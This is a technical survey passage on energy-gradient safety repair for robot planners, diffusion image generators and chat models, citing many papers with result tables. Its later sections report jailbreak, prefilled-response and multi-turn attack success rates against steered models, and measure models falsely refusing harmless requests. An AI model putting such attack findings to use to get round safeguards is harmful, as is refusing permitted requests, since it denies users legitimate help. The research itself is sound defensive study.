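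Suppose the waypoint at 0.6 is the third of ten, the others are all clear of the disc, and each action adds a displacement to the position. The first three actions all affect the third waypoint, so they all receive the same gradient. With η = 0.25 and no margin, one step changes each of them by 0.2. The third waypoint therefore moves to 1.2, a change of 0.6 instead of 0.2. All the later waypoints also move by 0.6, so the end of the path now misses its target. If J also includes a cost for missing the target, further steps can adjust the later actions to compensate.

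There may also be several ways around an obstacle, and gradient descent only finds one near its starting point. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) therefore runs Adam from eight starting plans, including braking, swerving, and accelerating then coasting. Where possible, it also starts from the plan chosen at the previous moment and keeps an unrefined copy of that plan as another option. Before each prediction, it clips acceleration and curvature to the car's limits. The paper claims only that each run finds a locally refined plan, which need not be the best one overall.

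### Gradients through a learned model

If the dynamics model is a neural network, gradient descent can exploit its errors. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues measured this on 50 maze tasks in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). As descent continued, the model predicted that the robot would end up closer and closer to its goal, but in the simulator the same actions brought it no closer. The *cross-entropy method*, which samples many action sequences and then samples again around the best ones, showed almost no gap between the model's predictions and the simulator.

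To fix the model, Agrawal and colleagues first ran descent's plans in the simulator and trained the model on what actually happened. This raised success in the maze from 68% to 88%, but made no difference on two other tasks. They then trained the model on inputs altered slightly to make its errors as large as possible. With this training, gradient planning succeeded 98% of the time in the maze, and its success on the other two tasks rose from 76% to 92% and from 80% to 96%. It matched or beat the cross-entropy method on all three tasks in about a tenth of the time. They attribute the improvement to a smoother objective with fewer local minima. These tests measured whether the robot reached a goal, but a safety energy computed on predicted states is open to the same problem.

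Long plans pose another difficulty, even if the model is exact. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model with a cost equal to the squared distance between the final state and the goal. If the model magnifies some controllable disturbance by a factor m > 1 at every step, the curvature of this cost is at least proportional to m^(2(T−1)) for a plan of T steps. With m = 1.1, this bound is about 2,000 times higher for 50 steps than for 10, and the largest gradient-descent step size guaranteed to work shrinks accordingly.

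### Optimizing the trajectory directly

The alternative is to treat the states as variables alongside the actions, and to penalize any mismatch between them:

Σ_t ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_(t+1)‖²

Moving one state now affects only the terms for the steps just before and after it. Psenka and colleagues prove that, for the linear model, the curvature has an upper bound that does not depend on the plan's length. But during optimization, the states need not form a path the robot could follow. The optimizer may settle on a path that runs straight through a wall, with some mismatch left over.

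Learned models can also be exploited, because small changes to a state can make their predictions wrong. Psenka and colleagues found that, in models that predict from camera images, a tiny change to a state far from the goal could make the model predict arrival in a single step. Their planner, GRASP, therefore blocks the gradient with respect to the model's input states. It also adds noise to the states to escape bad solutions, and regularly takes ordinary gradient steps through the full sequence of predictions.

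They tested the planners on pushing a T-shaped block to a target:

| Planner | Success with 40 steps | Success with 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the whole prediction | 51.0% | 6.4% |
| Direct optimization of states and actions | 15.0% | 0% |
| GRASP | 59.0% | 10.4% |
| Cross-entropy method | 61.4% | 2.8% |

Direct optimization did worst despite its bounded curvature, so curvature was not the main obstacle here. GRASP needed both approaches, since its success rate at 40 steps fell to 1.6% without the steps through the full prediction. Psenka and colleagues counted success inside the learned model, so the figures do not measure how often the plans would have worked in reality.

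### Planning as Descent

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025), in *Planning as Descent*, do without a dynamics model. They train an energy function on entire future trajectories, and it gives a low energy to those that are physically plausible and lead to a given goal. A trajectory z is a sequence of 80 vectors, each of which encodes one future state. The planner refines it with the update

z ← p(z − η∇E(z | z_past, g, h))

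where z_past encodes the recent states, g is the goal, and h is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how soon the robot should reach it. The function p is a small neural network called the *projector*. It is meant to return the trajectory to the *data manifold*, the thin region of all possible candidates in which realistic ones lie.

Training uses the same update. The procedure takes a recorded trajectory, declares one of its later states to be the goal, and mixes the encoded future z_clean with random noise ε:

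z₀ = √β·z_clean + √(1 − β)·ε

β is random, so some trajectories are almost intact and others are almost pure noise. The procedure then applies the update twice and adds up the distances between each result and z_clean. Training adjusts the encoder, the energy and the projector together to reduce this sum. This trains the energy's gradient for the same correction it will make in use. Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization follows the same principle. Here the recording supplies the correct answer, because the bad candidate is a damaged copy of a good one.

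In use, the planner starts from 768 trajectories of pure noise, each with its own random h, and applies the update twice to each. It then picks one at random from the five with the lowest energy, slightly favoring those that reach the goal sooner. A separate network computes the action that leads from the current state to the next one in the plan. The robot carries out that action and then plans again.

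Vélez García and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated arm that moves a cube. When they trained it on a narrow set of expert demonstrations, it succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 68% for GCIQL, the best earlier method. On noisier but more varied data, it reached 98% and GCIQL 99%, so the advantage is specific to narrow data. Vélez García and colleagues took the results for earlier methods from the benchmark's publication instead of rerunning those methods, although their planner had only a fifth as many training updates.

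Without the projector, success on the noisy data fell from 98% to 50%. Vélez García and colleagues explain that the energy gradient alone can push a trajectory towards vectors that do not correspond to any real state. They add that the projector would not work without the energy either, but report no experiment that tests this. They also did not measure how much of the success comes from descent and how much from having 768 candidates to choose from.

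Success also depends heavily on frequent replanning. When the robot carried out four actions before planning again, its success rate fell from 95% to 64% with the expert data and from 98% to 90% with the noisy data. When it carried out 16 actions, its success rate with the expert data was only 10%.

*Planning as Descent* uses a learned energy to score whether a plan is feasible and reaches the goal. It is not a safety method, because the energy does not represent harm. A motion that passes through a space where a person is standing could have a very low energy. The results do show that gradient descent on a learned energy can produce good plans, which is a precondition for repairing unsafe ones.

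A developer could make such a planner avoid danger by adding a separate safety energy. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* for LEAP, a planner for grid worlds and video games. LEAP's energy measures how unlikely each action is given all the others, so the planner can revise early actions in light of later ones. If a square becomes dangerous after training, the user adds an energy that is zero for plans that avoid the square and high for plans that enter it. LEAP's actions are discrete, like "turn left", so it lowers the total energy by resampling actions instead of following a gradient. In Planning as Descent, the gradient could include the safety term, but the projector has learned only to make trajectories realistic and might undo a safety correction.

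### Weighing safety against the task

Adding energies requires choosing how much weight to give safety. As in the disc example, a finite weight can leave the waypoint inside the obstacle. But larger weights increase the curvature, which requires smaller steps. With w = 99, the step size must be below 0.01.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, show that this conflict is general. They consider a task loss plus a weighted penalty on the squared distance to the safe set. The penalty's gradient is zero throughout the safe set, so if the task loss decreases outwards at the best safe point, the penalty does not counteract it there. The minimum of the sum then lies outside the safe set, at a distance equal to the length of the task gradient divided by the penalty weight.

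A developer can avoid the sum by handling the two goals at different times. *ShieldVLA* (2026) does this when training a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. In situations that a learned safety critic rates as unsafe, the training drops the task reward and uses only the critic's gradient.

Cao and Borrelli instead train a network by alternating between single steps that imitate an expert driver and blocks of safety steps. Each safety step finds the safe action nearest to each action the network outputs, then adjusts the network's weights to bring its actions closer to the safe ones. The blocks get longer as training proceeds. Cao and Borrelli prove that violations on the training states go to zero, provided that every safety step moves the network's actions consistently towards the safe set.

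They compared the methods on a simulated race car. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Training | Safety weight | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Weighted loss, at its best weight | 0.1 | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Weighted loss | 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
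| Alternating steps | 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

With the weighted loss, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe. In the alternating method, the weight only sets the size of the safety steps, but weights of 1 or less were still too small, and 12.7% of episodes had a violation. The alternating method also does more computation. When Cao and Borrelli ran the weighted loss at weight 10 with as many safety calculations as the alternating method, its violation rate fell from 20.7% to 5.7%.

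The method can stall if a block keeps the safe actions it calculated at the start as its targets and the network cannot produce exactly those actions. Recalculating the targets at every step avoids this, and in the race it cut violations from 6.1% to 1.0%. The method can also stall when few states need correcting. In a simpler control problem, only 1.5% of training states needed correcting, but more than 93% of the change from each safety block occurred in states that did not, because all states share the same network weights. Additional safety steps then brought the network no closer to the best safe behaviour.

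Corrections were rare in the race as well, so the proof does not cover it. Cao and Borrelli trace the benefit to the training data, which the car collected by driving with its current network while the expert supplied the right actions. The safety steps changed where the car drove during training, and therefore the data it learned from. When they trained a new network by imitation alone, 3.6% of episodes had a violation with data from an alternating run, compared with 30.6% with data from an imitation-only run.

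A loop that repairs a single action at run time changes only that action, so shared weights cannot make it stall. But it has to compute gradients whenever an action looks unsafe, while Cao and Borrelli's network, once trained, drives without correction.

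## Steering diffusion models while they generate

The correction loops described so far start from a complete action or plan. A diffusion model can be corrected earlier, because it builds its output gradually out of random noise. To train one, developers mix noise into real examples and teach a network to predict the noise from the mixture. The noisy version of an example x₀ is

x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε

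where ε is random noise and t is the noise level. As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, until almost nothing of the example remains. To generate something new, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The result may be an image or a robot's whole trajectory. *Guidance* adds the gradient of an energy to these steps, so that the output becomes safer as it takes shape.

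### Adding the gradient to each step

Let p(x) be the probability that the unguided model produces the output x. Guidance aims to sample from a different distribution:

p_safe(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(−wE(x))

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. The *guidance scale* w sets how strongly the energy affects these probabilities. An output gets a high probability only if it is likely under the diffusion model and has low energy.

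In each denoising step, the model proposes a bell curve with mean μ and variance Σ, and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner x from it. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, derive the guided version of this step for robot trajectories. They multiply the bell curve by the safety term and treat the energy as a straight slope near μ. The product is another bell curve with the same variance and a shifted mean:

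μ_guided = μ − wΣ∇E(μ)

(Their safety function is positive when safe, so its sign is reversed here.) Guidance therefore applies a repair step of size wΣ to the mean before the sampler draws from the curve. If one coordinate has mean 0.5, variance 0.04 and an energy gradient of 5, a scale of 1 moves the mean to 0.3 and a scale of 2 moves it to 0.1. Near the end of generation, when the variance might be only 0.0004, the same gradient moves the mean by 0.002 at a scale of 1, so this form of guidance can do little about a danger that appears only in the last steps.

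A larger scale gives the energy more influence, which helps only up to a point. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) guided a generator of celebrity faces towards images that a classifier labels as female. The images became more like real photographs of that class as the scale rose to about 40, but less like them at higher scales because the guidance overpowered the diffusion model.

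### Scoring an unfinished output

An energy network can score a finished plan directly, but halfway through diffusion the plan is still a mixture of signal and noise, which a network trained on finished outputs may score incorrectly. *GradCheck* (2024) reports that an image classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 26.65% on noisy ones.

The right energy for a noisy x_t depends on the finished outputs that it could still become. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is

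E_t(x_t) = −log( mean of exp(−wE(x₀)) )

where the mean runs over all clean outputs x₀ that could lie behind x_t, weighted by their probability. This energy already contains w, so its gradient takes the place of w∇E in the guided mean. Suppose x_t is equally likely to become a safe output with energy 0 or an unsafe one with energy 3. With w = 1, its exact energy is −log(0.5 + 0.5e^(−3)), or about 0.64. Nobody can compute this mean directly for a real model, since there are too many possible outputs, so developers use one of two approximations.

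A developer can train the energy network on noisy examples by adding noise to each training example, keeping its original energy as the label and typically minimizing the squared error. The network then learns the average energy, which in the example is 1.5 instead of 0.64. The slope is also wrong, because the average rises at a constant rate of 3 as the chance of an unsafe outcome goes from 0 to 1, while the exact energy rises at a rate of about 1 when that chance is 10% and about 6.6 when it is 90%. The network therefore pushes too hard on outputs that will probably be safe anyway, and less than half as hard as it should on those that will almost certainly be unsafe.

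Lu and colleagues remove this error with a contrastive loss similar to InfoNCE. They take K clean examples, add noise to each, and train a network f to minimize

L = −Σᵢ e^(−wE(x₀ⁱ)) · log [ e^(−f(x_tⁱ)) / Σⱼ e^(−f(x_tʲ)) ]

Clean examples with low energy get a large weight, so the network learns to give their noisy versions low energies. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the network's energy gradient is exactly the one needed to sample from the target distribution. An ordinary classifier trained on noisy examples also gives the exact gradient in the special case where the energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that an output is safe and w = 1.

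The other option is to score the model's current guess at the finished output. Subtracting the predicted noise ε_θ gives this *clean estimate*:

x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t·ε_θ(x_t)) / α_t

This works with any differentiable scorer already trained on clean data, so *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) classes it as training-free guidance. But the clean estimate is an average of the outputs that x_t could become. In the example, it would blend a safe image with an unsafe one, and the energy of the blend need not be close to 0.64. According to *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023), the clean estimate usually differs from the final image, and the mismatch is worst early on, when the image is noisiest.

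Vaeth and colleagues compared the two options on the face images. When applied directly to noisy images, a classifier trained on clean ones fell to chance accuracy before the noise process was a quarter complete, and guidance with it produced no usable images. Scoring the clean estimate restored its accuracy, but its gradients still changed more from step to step than those of a classifier trained on noisy images. They smoothed the gradients with a running average that keeps 99% of the previous direction at each step. With this smoothing, guidance with the clean-trained classifier produced images closer to real ones of the target class than guidance with the noise-trained classifier did.

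A scorer trained on noisy samples has to match the noise process of a particular diffusion model, and a developer has to retrain it when that process or the definition of unsafe changes. One trained on clean samples avoids this, but its gradient normally has to pass back through the diffusion model at every step, which takes far more memory. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) reports that guidance from a clean-trained scorer also needs more sampling steps for the same accuracy. This guidance is also more prone to adversarial gradients, which change the score without changing what the image shows.

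Both options have trouble with large scales. In the example, doubling w raises the exact energy from 0.64 to only 0.69, but many samplers double the gradient, as if the energy were 1.29. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make image models follow a prompt, departs from its target distribution when the scale exceeds 1.

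### Robot trajectories

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach to planning with a system called Diffuser. Diffuser addresses a problem that Agrawal and colleagues later measured, in which an optimizer exploits the errors of a learned dynamics model. It instead learns the distribution of whole trajectories and generates all the states and actions of a plan together.

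Janner and colleagues trained a second network, J, on noisy trajectories to predict a trajectory's total reward. At each denoising step, Diffuser moves the mean μ by αΣ∇J(μ), where α is the guidance scale. In this report's terms, the energy is −J. After each step, Diffuser also resets the first state of the plan to the robot's actual state. The robot carries out the first action of the finished plan, then the process repeats.

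Because the diffusion model does not depend on the reward, developers can reuse it with a different guide or add several gradients together. In simulated walking and running tasks, Diffuser performed about as well as earlier methods. When Janner and colleagues used it only as a dynamics model inside a conventional optimizer, it did no better than random. Diffuser guides plans towards reward, not safety, and its squared-error training gives the inexact guidance described above. Lu and colleagues compared their method with Diffuser on nine of these tasks, where theirs averaged 86.6 points and Diffuser 75.3. However, their method guides single actions instead of whole plans, so the gap does not measure the benefit of exact guidance alone.

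Janner and colleagues also generated new plans by adding some noise to the previous plan and then removing it. This worked almost as well with a tenth of the usual denoising steps. A system could use the same procedure to repair a finished but unsafe plan by adding a safety energy while it removes the noise.

CoBL-Diffusion guides the plan with two gradients as it is generated. The gradient of a barrier function pushes the plan away from obstacles, and a second gradient pulls it towards the goal. Sayar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm among fixed obstacles. It reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials but met every safety constraint in only 5% of them. With moving obstacles, it met every constraint in 10% to 80% of trials across three scenarios.

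The 5% may be due more to the energy than to guidance. The arm also had to stay inside a permitted area, but the barrier function that Sayar and colleagues describe covers only obstacles. If CoBL-Diffusion's energy had no term for the area, no guidance scale could have made the arm stay inside it. Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* that a smooth safety energy is often hard to write for complicated obstacles or robot shapes, and that guidance can leave a plan the robot physically cannot follow.

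### Images

Image models usually follow a prompt through classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third prediction, using a text that lists unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and drug use. The sampler then steers away from what this text would add to the image.

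The method follows the gradient of an energy without using a separate energy network. The difference between the model's prediction with the unsafe text and its prediction without any text is proportional to the gradient of the model's own estimate of how likely the image is to show the unsafe concepts. To keep changes small, the sampler corrects only the parts of the prediction where the user's prompt pulls towards the unsafe text. All settings except the strongest also leave the first few steps uncorrected so that the overall composition can form.

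Schramowski and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 prompts from real users that seemed likely to produce inappropriate images. Two automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images without steering and 9% with the strongest steering. Since the classifiers' false-alarm rate was also about 9%, many of the remaining flagged images may have been harmless. Image quality fell by one measure, FID, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. It rose from 14.43 to 18.76. However, about 64% of users rated the steered images at least as good as the originals.

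This approach relies on what the image model itself has learned about unsafe content. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) instead takes the energy from a separate, existing model and trains neither model further. Tan, Cai and Asif tried two scorers.

The first is CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, where a picture lies close to its description. The energy compares the image with 17 words related to nudity and with 100 names of everyday things, such as "apple" and "bed". It rises when the image is closer to the first list, and a single strong match is enough to raise it. The second scorer is InternVL2-8B, which answers questions about images. Tan and colleagues ask it whether the image contains revealing nudity or sexual content, and define the energy as

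E = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

Both energies are low for safe images and differentiable with respect to the image. Each of the 50 denoising steps then runs as follows:

1. The diffusion model takes its usual step.
2. The system computes the clean estimate, decodes it into an image and calculates its energy E.
3. It converts the energy into a probability, P = 1/(1 + e^(−E)).
4. If P is above 0.5, it adds some fresh noise and moves the unfinished image by −10·P·∇E. Otherwise it changes nothing.

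The system follows the gradient of E rather than that of P, which is flatter. As the algorithm is written, the gradient passes through the scorer and the image decoder but not through the diffusion network, because step 2 reuses the noise prediction from step 1. This avoids much of the usual memory use. The clean estimate was also useful early in generation. Tan and colleagues found that both scorers could distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones at that stage, and that a celebrity's face was recognisable by step 10.

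They tested the system on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four sets of prompts that other researchers had designed to get past safety measures. A separate nudity detector judged the finished images:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Unsafe without steering | Unsafe with CLIP | Unsafe with InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 147 | 93.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 79 | 74.7% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 95.2% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
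| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 67.6% | 21.8% | 7.8% |

CURE, a method that edits the image model's weights, did about as well on the first two sets but left 16.9% and 28.1% of images unsafe on the other two. The detector was not one of the scorers, so these results are stronger evidence than a fall in the energy would be. But the prompts came from existing collections, so the results do not show how well the system would resist prompts written to defeat it.

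Steering hardly affected image quality on 30,000 ordinary captions. FID rose from 20.50 to 20.73 with CLIP and to 21.11 with InternVL2. Generating an image took 4.0 seconds without steering, 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with InternVL2.

The effect on quality was much worse with newer image models. On Stable Diffusion 3, steering with CLIP cut the share of unsafe images from 57–70% to 14–22%, but FID on the ordinary captions rose from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues describe this as slight degradation, although the score nearly doubled. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, FID rose from 25.60 to 35.28. The system is supposed to leave harmless images alone, so these large increases suggest that CLIP often misclassified their clean estimates as unsafe. Tan and colleagues also noticed unnatural fine texture in some steered images, and suspect that the corrections push generation off its normal path.

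A larger scorer did not always work better. The 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 left more unsafe images than the 2-billion-parameter version on all four prompt sets. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, suppressed nudity well but severely damaged ordinary images.

This design lets a developer forbid something new by adding words to a list. Tan and colleagues used it to suppress the faces of up to 18 celebrities at once while leaving others recognisable. However, they checked the results with a smaller version of CLIP, which may miss some of the same things the scorer misses.

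### Why some unsafe outputs remain

Even perfect guidance would not remove every unsafe output. The target distribution multiplies each output's probability by exp(−wE), which is never zero if the energy is finite. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are unsafe and each has energy 3, while safe outputs have energy 0. With w = 1, the unsafe share after exact sampling is

0.1·e^(−3) / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−3)) ≈ 0.0055

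or about 0.55%. In other words, guidance divides the odds of an unsafe output by e³, which is about 20.

The share of outputs that remain unsafe therefore depends heavily on the share that were unsafe before steering. If a hostile prompt makes 95% of outputs unsafe, the same energy still leaves 49% unsafe, and getting down to 0.55% would take an energy of about 8.1. InternVL2 cut unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion from 95.2% to 11.5%, the reduction that exact sampling would give with an energy gap of about 5.

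Raising the guidance scale lowers the share of unsafe outputs, but it also magnifies energy differences among safe ones. If one harmless image has energy 0.5 and another has energy 0, a scale of 1 reduces the first image's probability relative to the second's to 61% of its original value, and a scale of 10 reduces it to less than 1%. The model then rarely generates harmless images to which the scorer assigns slightly elevated energy.

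A true constraint would give every unsafe output infinite energy. Kim and colleagues define their target distribution this way, multiplying a trajectory's probability by 1 if it satisfies the constraints and by 0 otherwise. This energy has no gradient to follow because it is flat on both sides of the boundary and jumps in between. Their planner instead simulates many candidate trajectories and switches to a backup controller wherever one would become unsafe. Methods such as SafeDiffuser solve a constrained optimization problem at every denoising step.

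## Correcting language model outputs through hidden states and tokens

Gradient-based repair needs values that can change by small amounts, such as a joint angle or the brightness of a pixel. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and one token cannot change gradually into another. A finished sentence therefore has no gradient to follow. Trying every alternative is infeasible, because a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different texts of 20 tokens.

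Researchers get around this in two ways. They can replace the tokens with continuous vectors, adjust the vectors using the gradient, and round the result back to tokens. Or they can change the model's hidden states, which are already continuous, as it generates text.

### Relaxing tokens and rounding back

A language model represents a token as a *one-hot vector*, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. Multiplying this vector by a table gives the token's *embedding*, a vector that often has thousands of numbers. A *relaxation* allows values between 0 and 1, for example 0.6 for "knife" and 0.4 for "spoon". The table then gives a blend of their embeddings. A neural network can score this blend, so the energy has a gradient with respect to the values. At the end, the method has to convert each blend back into a real token.

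Rounding a repaired embedding to the nearest token can undo the repair. Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings are single numbers, with one token at 0 and its nearest neighbour at 1. A repair step from 0 to 0.4 has no effect, because 0.4 rounds back to 0. A step to 0.6 rounds to 1, but the gradient at 0 only predicts the energy close to 0, so the energy at 1 may be higher than at 0.

Two methods from 2022 handle the rounding differently. COLD decoding, by Qin, Welleck and colleagues, represents a whole text as one vector of token scores per position. It lowers an energy that combines fluency with the user's constraints, adding random noise to each gradient step. It rounds only at the end, choosing at each position from the tokens to which the language model gives high probability. MuCoLa, by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, adjusts token embeddings instead of scores, and after every step replaces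 each one with the nearest embedding of a real token.

More recent work has applied the idea to chat models, using a *reward model* as the scorer. A reward model is a network trained to predict how highly people would rate a response, so the negative of the predicted rating can serve as an energy. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested one such method, SEA, which applies noisy gradient steps to the token scores. They report that SEA often produces incoherent text and that it lowered the average helpfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B from 8.03 to 7.34.

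Their own method uses the gradient only to choose among real tokens. The gradient of the energy with respect to a one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If the current token's entry is 2 and another token's entry is −1, swapping them should lower the energy by about 3. One backward pass therefore ranks every possible replacement. Like the estimate in the rounding example, this prediction extends a straight line across a jump, so the method also checks what happens after the swap:

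1. While the language model writes, the system measures how uncertain it is about the next token.
2. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system inserts the token that the gradient ranks best.
3. The language model continues from there until the next uncertain position.
4. The system repeats this a few times with new tokens, then keeps the continuation with the highest reward.

Lin and Zhang tested this on harmful requests where the attacker also supplies the opening words of a compliant response. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model and 26.2% of the time with their method. Generating 64 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward lowered the rate to 34.3%. When they kept the procedure but drew the inserted tokens from the language model instead of the gradient, the rate was 38.0%, so the gradient contributes. With a 3-billion-parameter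 model and a weaker reward model, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

### Early work on hidden states

Changing hidden states avoids rounding because the language model still picks each token, but from altered probabilities. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM; Dathathri et al., 2020) uses the gradient of a small classifier that recognises, for example, a positive tone. Before each new token, PPLM follows this gradient to adjust the model's stored activations for the text so far, then recomputes the next token's probabilities.

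A classifier that sees only the text so far may miss where a response is heading. RE-Control, by Kong and colleagues (2024), trains a network to predict from the current hidden state how much reward the finished response will earn. During generation, it moves the hidden state along the gradient of that prediction. Ahmed and Begum's long-horizon energy serves the same purpose for a robot. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that methods like RE-Control need large datasets and costly training, and that optimizing during generation slows the model down.

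### Energy Landscape Steering: labels and training

Jiang and colleagues trained their contrastive energy function for a method called Energy Landscape Steering, which needs only 2,000 training prompts. Its main purpose is to stop chat models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as "How do I treat a burn?", without making them more willing to help with harmful ones. The labels therefore depend on both the request and the response:

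| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Good | Bad (false refusal) |
| Harmful request | Bad (jailbreak) | Good |

The energy therefore measures whether the response suits the request, and a repair can make the model either more or less willing to answer.

Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from CARES-21K, a collection of medical safety prompts, and had the unmodified language model respond to each. A program labelled each response a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and an answer otherwise. Every hidden state recorded from a response received that response's label.

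Two details of the published method leave some doubt about the labels. First, the pseudocode sorts states by refusal alone, so it would count refusing a request for a weapon as bad. The results below fit the table better than the pseudocode, since the models did not become generally more willing to help with harmful requests. Second, the only training prompt that Jiang and colleagues print as an example of a harmless one asks how to break into a network and distribute patients' health data. Unless this is a mix-up in the appendix, some of the training labels rewarded the wrong behaviour.

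They trained a separate energy network with four hidden layers for each layer of the language model, using the InfoNCE loss with a temperature of 0.1. They then ranked the networks by how well each separated good from bad states on held-out data, and used only the best for steering.

Steering Llama-3.1-8B worked best when applied to the best 15 of its 32 layers. The model then answered 82.6% of a set of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 79.2% when only the best 5 layers were steered. Steering a block of 11 neighbouring layers gave 80.3% for the middle block, 78.1% for the last and 74.6% for the first.

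### The step at each token

As the language model writes, the system applies the usual repair step to the hidden state h in each chosen layer. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, by taking the dot product of h and that token's weight vector w. A repair in the last layer therefore changes the logit by −η(w·∇E), where η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and w·∇E is 4 for "Sorry" and −2 for "Sure", the logit of "Sorry" falls by 0.4 and that of "Sure" rises by 0.2. This multiplies the odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A change in an earlier layer first passes through the remaining layers, so its effect on the logits has no such simple formula.

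Jiang and colleagues describe the correction as a single gradient step per token, and prove that a small enough step lowers the learned energy. In their settings, however, they list 3 steps per token for Llama-3.1-8B and 12 for Llama-2-7B. The step size ranges from 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.95 for Llama-2-7B and 1.0 for the smallest model, and they had to find it by trial for each model.

TAIL-Safe leaves an action alone if its energy is low enough, but Energy Landscape Steering has no such threshold and changes the hidden states at every token. Jiang and colleagues rely on the gradient being small wherever the energy is already low. The InfoNCE loss does not guarantee this, but the test results suggest that it held for ordinary questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed at 68.1% on a general knowledge test and fell from 31.8% to 31.6% on a mathematics test. *Selective Safety Steering via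 Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters tokens instead of using gradients, and bounds how often the filter interferes with safe responses.

### Results and their limits

Jiang and colleagues measured how often five models answered 264 sensitive but harmless requests and two sets of harmful ones, before and after steering:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered (100 prompts) | Harmful requests answered (512 prompts) |
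|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 82.6% | 10.0% → 10.0% | 10.7% → 9.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% → 78.4% | 3.0% → 3.0% | 1.6% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5% → 97.2% | 49.0% → 43.0% | 61.5% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% → 80.6% | 12.0% → 11.0% | 28.3% → 23.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% → 84.8% | 14.0% → 10.0% | 20.1% → 18.9% |

The largest gains were on the two Llama models, which had refused harmless requests most often. Llama-2-7B was also the only model that answered more harmful requests than before. The rise from 1.6% to 2.5% is about 5 more answers among 512 prompts, which could be chance. All five models are small and came out between 2023 and 2025, so the results may not carry over to the much larger systems now in use.

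Several other methods add a vector to the hidden state to reduce refusals, without training an energy function. The best of these on Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer, came close to Energy Landscape Steering, answering 81.1% of the harmless requests. But it raised the share of harmful requests answered in the larger set from 10.7% to 13.5%, whereas Energy Landscape Steering lowered it slightly. The main advantage of the learned energy was therefore that it distinguished harmless from harmful requests more reliably.

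Steering also helped against some attacks designed to get past refusals. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.5% to 20.7%, but on another it barely changed, from 22.3% to 21.9%. In conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns, the success rate fell from 76% to 32%. The conversation test measured how well existing attacks transferred to the steered model, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the steering.

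The method adds little delay. For 512 harmful prompts, the average time per prompt rose from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds, or about 3%, and peak memory use did not change. The other steering methods took 1.76 to 1.81 seconds. The added delay is small partly because the energy networks are small. With the published layer sizes, each has about 12 million weights, so 15 of them add roughly 2% to a model with 8 billion. However, the model refused most of these prompts, and Jiang and colleagues do not report times for long answers separately.

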